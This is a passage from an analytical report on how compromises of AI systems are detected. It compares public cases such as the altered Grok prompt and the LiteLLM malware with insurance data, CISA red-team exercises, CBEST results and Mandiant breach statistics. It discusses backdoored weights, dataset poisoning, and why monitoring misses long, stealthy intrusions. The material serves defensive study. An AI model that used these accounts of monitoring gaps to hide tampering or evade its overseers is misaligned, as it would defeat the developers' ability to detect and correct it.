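People outside the companies concerned found all eight cases. Some of the categories overlap, since the engineer who discovered the LiteLLM attack was also a user, and an outside researcher ran the Hugging Face scan. Many outside researchers choose their own steps, so they could count as red teams in the broad sense. Counting them this way would make open-ended testing look more successful, although CrowdStrike used a fixed set of prompts.

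Controls were poor at detecting compromises first but more useful afterwards. Amazon's staff found the malicious code in the project's history, and the missing GitHub release helped show that something was wrong with LiteLLM. In all three unproven cases, outsiders had no comparable record of the model's training.

The cases only partly support the idea that real compromises leave traces outside the model. The first sign of the LiteLLM attack was a frozen computer, and Düzgün found the Hugging Face malware from the structure of the files. But Grok's strange answers were the first sign that its prompt had been changed. All three unproven suspicions began with a model's behaviour.

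The five confirmed compromises involved prompts, templates and ordinary software, which people can read once they know where to look. None involved a model's weights or training data, so they provide almost no evidence about which approach would find a backdoor in the weights.

### Compromises missing from the public record

These eight cases include only compromises that were discovered, so they are not a random sample. Several became public because the attacker was careless or the effects were obvious. Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, and LiteLLM's malware crashed the computer it was meant to steal from. A compromised coding model that occasionally made a subtle mistake would attract much less attention.

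Even known attacks can be much larger than the first reports suggest. In June 2026, attackers added files to public code projects to steal passwords from developers who opened the projects in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's projects, according to StepSecurity (2026). The security company SafeDep listed 123 infected projects on 5 June. Six days later, a new search found 58 possibly infected projects, 41 of them not on the original list. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* says that both numbers are too low and that most of the infected projects were still online.

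The public record also leaves out most of the attacks that controls prevented. If xAI's review process had stopped the change to Grok's prompt, users would never have heard about it. If attackers made 100 attempts, controls stopped 90, and outsiders discovered five of the ten that succeeded, the public would hear about those five but none of the 90. The table therefore cannot show that routine controls are ineffective.

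The same applies to companies' own red teams. A company that finds a backdoor before releasing a model can quietly discard the model, and has little reason to tell customers or competitors. Outside researchers usually want to publish what they find, and security companies can use their discoveries to advertise their products.

Controls can also fail unnoticed. In May 2026, attackers forged valid cryptographic provenance for malicious packages, according to VentureBeat. An organisation that checked only the provenance would have recorded those packages as safe.

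Public models also get more scrutiny than private ones. Anyone can download R1 and test it without DeepSeek's filters, and Grok answers questions in public on X. Düzgün could scan every public model on Hugging Face but not companies' private models. Few outsiders can examine a bank's private model, and a developer's most advanced unreleased models may be visible only to its own staff.

Attackers have reached the suppliers of AI companies. In May 2026, a poisoned extension for Visual Studio Code led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that the extension was available for only about 18 minutes and that the AI companies OpenAI and Mistral AI were among the other victims. This doesn't mean that anyone changed the two companies' models, but if someone had, outsiders would have been unlikely to find out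 unless the companies told them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats. If developers also reported the attacks they stopped, the centre could compare how often controls, red teams and outsiders each detect tampering. The comparison would still leave out compromises that none of them noticed.

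## Breach, insurance and red-team records from organisations

Public cases of compromised AI systems leave out most attacks that controls stopped. Insurers, regulators and security companies have records on many organisations, including some that were never breached. These records are better evidence on whether organisations that follow frameworks suffer fewer compromises, although nearly all of them concern ordinary cybersecurity.

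These records still matter for AI because AI developers rely on much the same kinds of laptops, cloud accounts, suppliers and passwords as banks do. An attacker who wants to swap a model or edit a private dataset usually has to get past these first. Developers also belong to the high-tech sector, which was the most frequent target in the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the sector's share at 17%, ahead of finance at 14.6%.

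The similarity between banks and AI developers does not extend to the model. A bank can check an altered payment against other records, but a developer has no independent record of what a model's weights ought to be. An attacker can also get a poisoned web page into a dataset without a break-in, and banks face no equivalent attack.

### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for basic protection against common internet attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes the lower of the scheme's two levels as a verified self-assessment covering five areas, including firewalls.

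In October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without one, and concluded that the scheme "is working" (The Record). An earlier official figure was 80% fewer claims. According to CyberSmart (2024), which sells help with certification, that figure came from comparing certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. It is easier to interpret than the minister's figure because differences in cover can't explain the result.

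Neither figure shows how many claims the certificate prevents, because careful firms are more likely to seek one. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and certification does not change either chance. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified firms are, 1.9% of certified firms will claim each year, compared with 9.1% of uncertified firms, which is a 79% lower rate.

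The real difference between careful and careless firms may be smaller than that, and the controls very probably help. But selection is a serious concern because so few organisations take part. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations were certified, out of more than five million eligible.

Firms that get certified only because a customer insists would make a better comparison. In the speech, which the UK government published, Clark said that organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving suppliers. This is somewhat better evidence, though these organisations probably choose their suppliers more carefully in other ways too. The government could get a much clearer answer by offering free certification to randomly chosen applicants and comparing their later insurance claims with those of the other applicants.

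The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* summarises the official evaluation, which concludes that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that also use other standards. Part of the evidence is opinion. CyberSmart reports that 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but people who have paid for a certificate may be inclined to agree.

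Insurance claims data also cover only the incidents that firms notice. Ransomware is hard to miss because the attacker locks the victim's files and demands money, but a firm whose coding model occasionally writes insecure code may never notice the problem, and so may never file a claim.

### Which controls go with fewer breaches

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, examines individual controls instead of certificates. Its analysts note that companies had usually relied on expert opinion to decide which controls mattered. The strongest result was for automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to servers and operating systems. Firms that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, according to Insurance Business.

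A later study, described in TheNote's *Cybersecurity signals*, compared thousands of organisations' self-assessment answers with insurance claims. One of the controls was endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and workstations for suspicious activity. Marsh reports that each additional 25% of machines covered was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Full coverage would therefore be associated with a likelihood about 34% lower than no coverage if the reductions compound, or 40% lower if they add. Login checks that resist phishing were associated with a 9% lower likelihood than those that don't.

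These are correlations, and they could overstate or understate how well the controls work. A firm that protects every laptop probably has a larger security team, which would make the software look more effective than it is. But the software also reveals breaches that other firms would miss, which would make it look less effective. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate their controls in self-assessments, since Marsh McLennan says insurers now require certain controls before they will provide cover.

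The finding about coverage is relevant to the dispute over frameworks because a checklist may record only whether an organisation has a control. An organisation with endpoint detection on a quarter of its machines could tick the same box as one with it on all of them. Similarly, an AI developer could tick a box for hashing its training data even if it hashes only its main training set and not the smaller datasets it uses later.

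### Good practice against AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It wrote that cyber security best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were using software originally designed for red teams.

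CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) likewise found that the tools increased the speed and scale of attacks without changing the techniques or the vulnerabilities that attackers target. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is separate from CAISI, which tests AI models. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations.

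This judgement comes from experienced investigators and favours frameworks, because they already contain most of the advice. But the NCSC did not say how many victims held a certificate or believed they were following good practice. Its statement also covers only the attacks it had seen, which were easy to detect. The NCSC described the AI tools as noisy and warned that future ones might not be.

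Partial compliance also gives less protection against AI attackers. According to the NCSC, these tools search exhaustively and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. An organisation that has patched 98% of its 500 servers still has ten open to attack. A human intruder might give up before finding one, but a program that tries every server will find all ten.

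A week later, the NCSC warned in a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC's November judgement may therefore quickly become outdated.

For AI developers, the judgement applies to break-ins such as the one that altered Amazon Q, but not to poisoned web pages.

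### What CISA's red teams found

CISA also runs attack exercises against real organisations and occasionally publishes the results. These reports show how organisations with existing security controls cope with a skilled intruder.

In 2022, a large critical infrastructure organisation with what CISA (2023) calls "a mature cyber posture" asked CISA to test its security. CISA's red team got into the network, stayed there and moved between sites. The organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Login prompts that required a second form of identification did keep the team out of a sensitive business system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another such system, but the assessment period ended first, a time limit that a real attacker would not have had.

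The next exercise is more directly relevant to frameworks because the target was a federal agency, and US law requires civilian agencies to apply NIST's security controls. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, the agency did not notice the team for five months. The team entered through a device with a known flaw and promptly told its contacts at the agency, who took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The agency also collected and analysed its logs poorly.

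The agency also mostly looked for known signs of attack, such as the signatures of existing malware, which made it harder to notice a team that used other methods. Kutscher likewise advises organisations not to rely only on fixed indicators of compromise, because attackers change their servers quickly and write custom malware.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a third exercise, requested by another critical infrastructure organisation. The team got in through a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a server remotely, and then compromised business systems. MeriTalk reports that the web shell was left over from an earlier security assessment by another company. AI red teams that plant backdoors for practice could make a similar mistake if one of their models ended up in a real product. The isolated replica that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would reduce this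 risk.

### Two organisations, two responses

A report from August 2026 is the most informative because CISA tested two organisations at the same time and got different results (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*).

At the government organisation, the team sent phishing emails from an internal address and got into several workstations. It then gained greater privileges and reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources. The organisation's software raised alerts, mostly of low and medium severity, but the security staff didn't respond. The team knew this because it was reading the staff's email. Thousands of false positives, some rated more severe, had obscured the real alerts.

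At the water organisation, three people clicked a malicious link, and the security staff isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the exercise, the red team had to ask its contacts inside the organisation for the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. With that access, it reached sensitive systems and the cloud. The defenders caught it again when it reached a computer protecting the network that runs the physical equipment.

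*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) gives a bleaker account of the same exercise, in which both organisations lost full control of their networks. The two accounts are consistent, because the water organisation lost control only after its own contacts had let the team back in. Even so, its staff were much quicker to notice a malicious link than to notice an intruder already inside.

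A list of controls might not have distinguished the two organisations well, because both had software that raised alerts and the same gaps in cloud security, such as no process for revoking stolen access tokens. They differed in whether people dealt with the alerts. A red team can test this directly, while a reviewer would have to read the alert records and work out which alerts mattered.

Staff at an AI developer could easily overlook real warnings too, because a data check like Lamerton and Roger's would produce thousands of false alarms on a large dataset.

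CISA's reports cannot show how often red teams succeed in general. Most of the organisations volunteered, and CISA publishes few of its assessments, probably choosing those with the most useful lessons. The teams, like those in Eligible Receiver 97, were not looking for intruders who had already got in.

### Red teaming inside a structured scheme

British financial regulators have combined the two approaches in a scheme called CBEST. Specialist firms first study which attackers might plausibly target a particular bank or insurer. A red team then imitates those attackers on the institution's live systems. The institution then has to plan how to fix what the team found, with clear responsibilities and deadlines. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU scheme has a similar design.

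CBEST sets the stages of each test, but the red team can change its tactics during the attack. This structure addresses part of Feffer and colleagues' criticism of AI red teaming, because every test has a stated threat, a common form and a follow-up. It also lets the regulators combine results from different firms.

Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) brings together 13 assessments, in which red teams used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The published total does not include failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. The weaknesses were mostly basic:

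- Some systems lacked patches or had insecure settings.
- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders.
- Helpdesks gave help to callers without properly checking who they were.
- Some monitoring was too poorly tuned to catch an attack in its early stages.
- Some firms did not separate the systems where they develop software from the ones their customers use.

The last of these would be particularly dangerous at an AI company, because an intruder who reached a research computer might be able to change the deployed model.

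The regulators matched every weakness to an entry in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, so the red teams mainly found that firms had not properly done things that a well-known framework already recommends. This supports using frameworks as a list of what to do, but it counts against treating a firm's own account of its controls as proof that they work. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that these gaps persist even in some of the most heavily regulated institutions in the world.

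The same publication gives a reason to be careful with self-assessments. Firms rated their own ability to gather and use information about threats, and on average they exceeded their targets in all four areas. These scores don't contradict the red-team tests, because they measure something different from the defences the red teams attacked. But Cyber Essentials' basic certificate and Marsh McLennan's later study also start from what organisations say about themselves, and no red team checked the answers in either case.

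Firms that have been through such tests seem to value them. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, discussed the tests with a group of 139 firms (FCA, 2025). According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the firms thought CBEST and a related scheme were likely to identify vulnerabilities, and they struggled with minor flaws that become serious in combination. A commentary on Mondaq goes further and calls these schemes the most effective way to find previously unknown vulnerabilities. The firms' opinions can't establish that, and neither can CBEST's results, because nobody ran a conventional audit on the same 13 firms for the same amount of time.

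CBEST's results also do not show whether tested firms later suffer fewer breaches. The regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. That might mean firms are slow to improve, or only that the regulators test different firms each year.

CBEST would be fairly easy to adapt to AI. Its most common scenarios are a compromised supplier, a deceived employee and a malicious insider, and someone could plausibly tamper with a model through any of the three. An AI version would also need something like the second part of Banerjee and Aarne's proposed exercise, in which the attackers tamper with a model.

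### Who notices a breach first

The table shows the source of the first warning for breaches that Mandiant investigated in 2025, as reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

| Who gave the first warning | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The new figure is an improvement on 2024, when organisations found only 43% of breaches themselves. It is also much better than the record for AI systems, where outsiders found all eight public cases. The difference is at least partly because Mandiant's figures include breaches that its clients investigated privately, while the AI record covers only public cases.

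Mandiant's sample has its own bias because it includes only breaches that someone discovered and thought serious enough to bring in investigators. The figures also don't show whether controls or free searching work better, because a warning from inside the organisation could come from an automatic alert or a threat hunt. Mandiant recommends both, along with regular red-team exercises that measure how long defenders take to respond.

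Intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean workers hired under false identities. These cases are probably the closest match for someone who wants to plant a backdoor, because the attacker gains by staying hidden, whereas ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid.

Long intrusions also make records less useful, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. The espionage intrusions lasted a median of 122 days, so in at least half of them a 90-day limit would have erased the logs from the first day. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted an average of 393 days. An AI developer may need to keep logs for even longer, because someone could poison a dataset months before training starts, and the model might then stay in use for a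 year or more.

### Counting compromised models

None of these records counts compromised AI models. Mandiant reports that 36% of the malware families it observed in 2025 were "backdoors", but it uses the word for programs that let an intruder back into a computer. Its AI findings mainly concern attackers who use AI. For example, one password-stealing program looked for AI tools on the victim's computer and used them to search for access tokens. This could be a first step towards tampering with a developer's code, but the figures don't show whether anyone has gone on to do so.

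Insurance data are unlikely to fill the gap soon, because a firm has to notice a loss and trace it to the model before it can claim. A survey of AI developers could establish which controls they use and how often they run red-team exercises. To show whether these measures work, researchers would also need to compare the answers with what later happened to the developers, as Marsh McLennan did when it matched questionnaire answers to insurance claims.

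A useful dataset would record how many models each developer examined, including the clean ones. Without that number, ten reported backdoors could mean either that tampering is common or that one developer searched very thoroughly. For each confirmed compromise, the dataset would give the dates of the change and its discovery, the part of the system affected, and the check or person that found it. It would also include attempts that controls blocked.

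Developers could collect some of this information without waiting for a real attack. CISA's red teams measure how long they can stay in a network before anyone notices. An AI developer could ask a trusted team to make a harmless change to a dataset, a saved copy of a model or a system prompt without warning the security staff, then record how long the staff take to find it.
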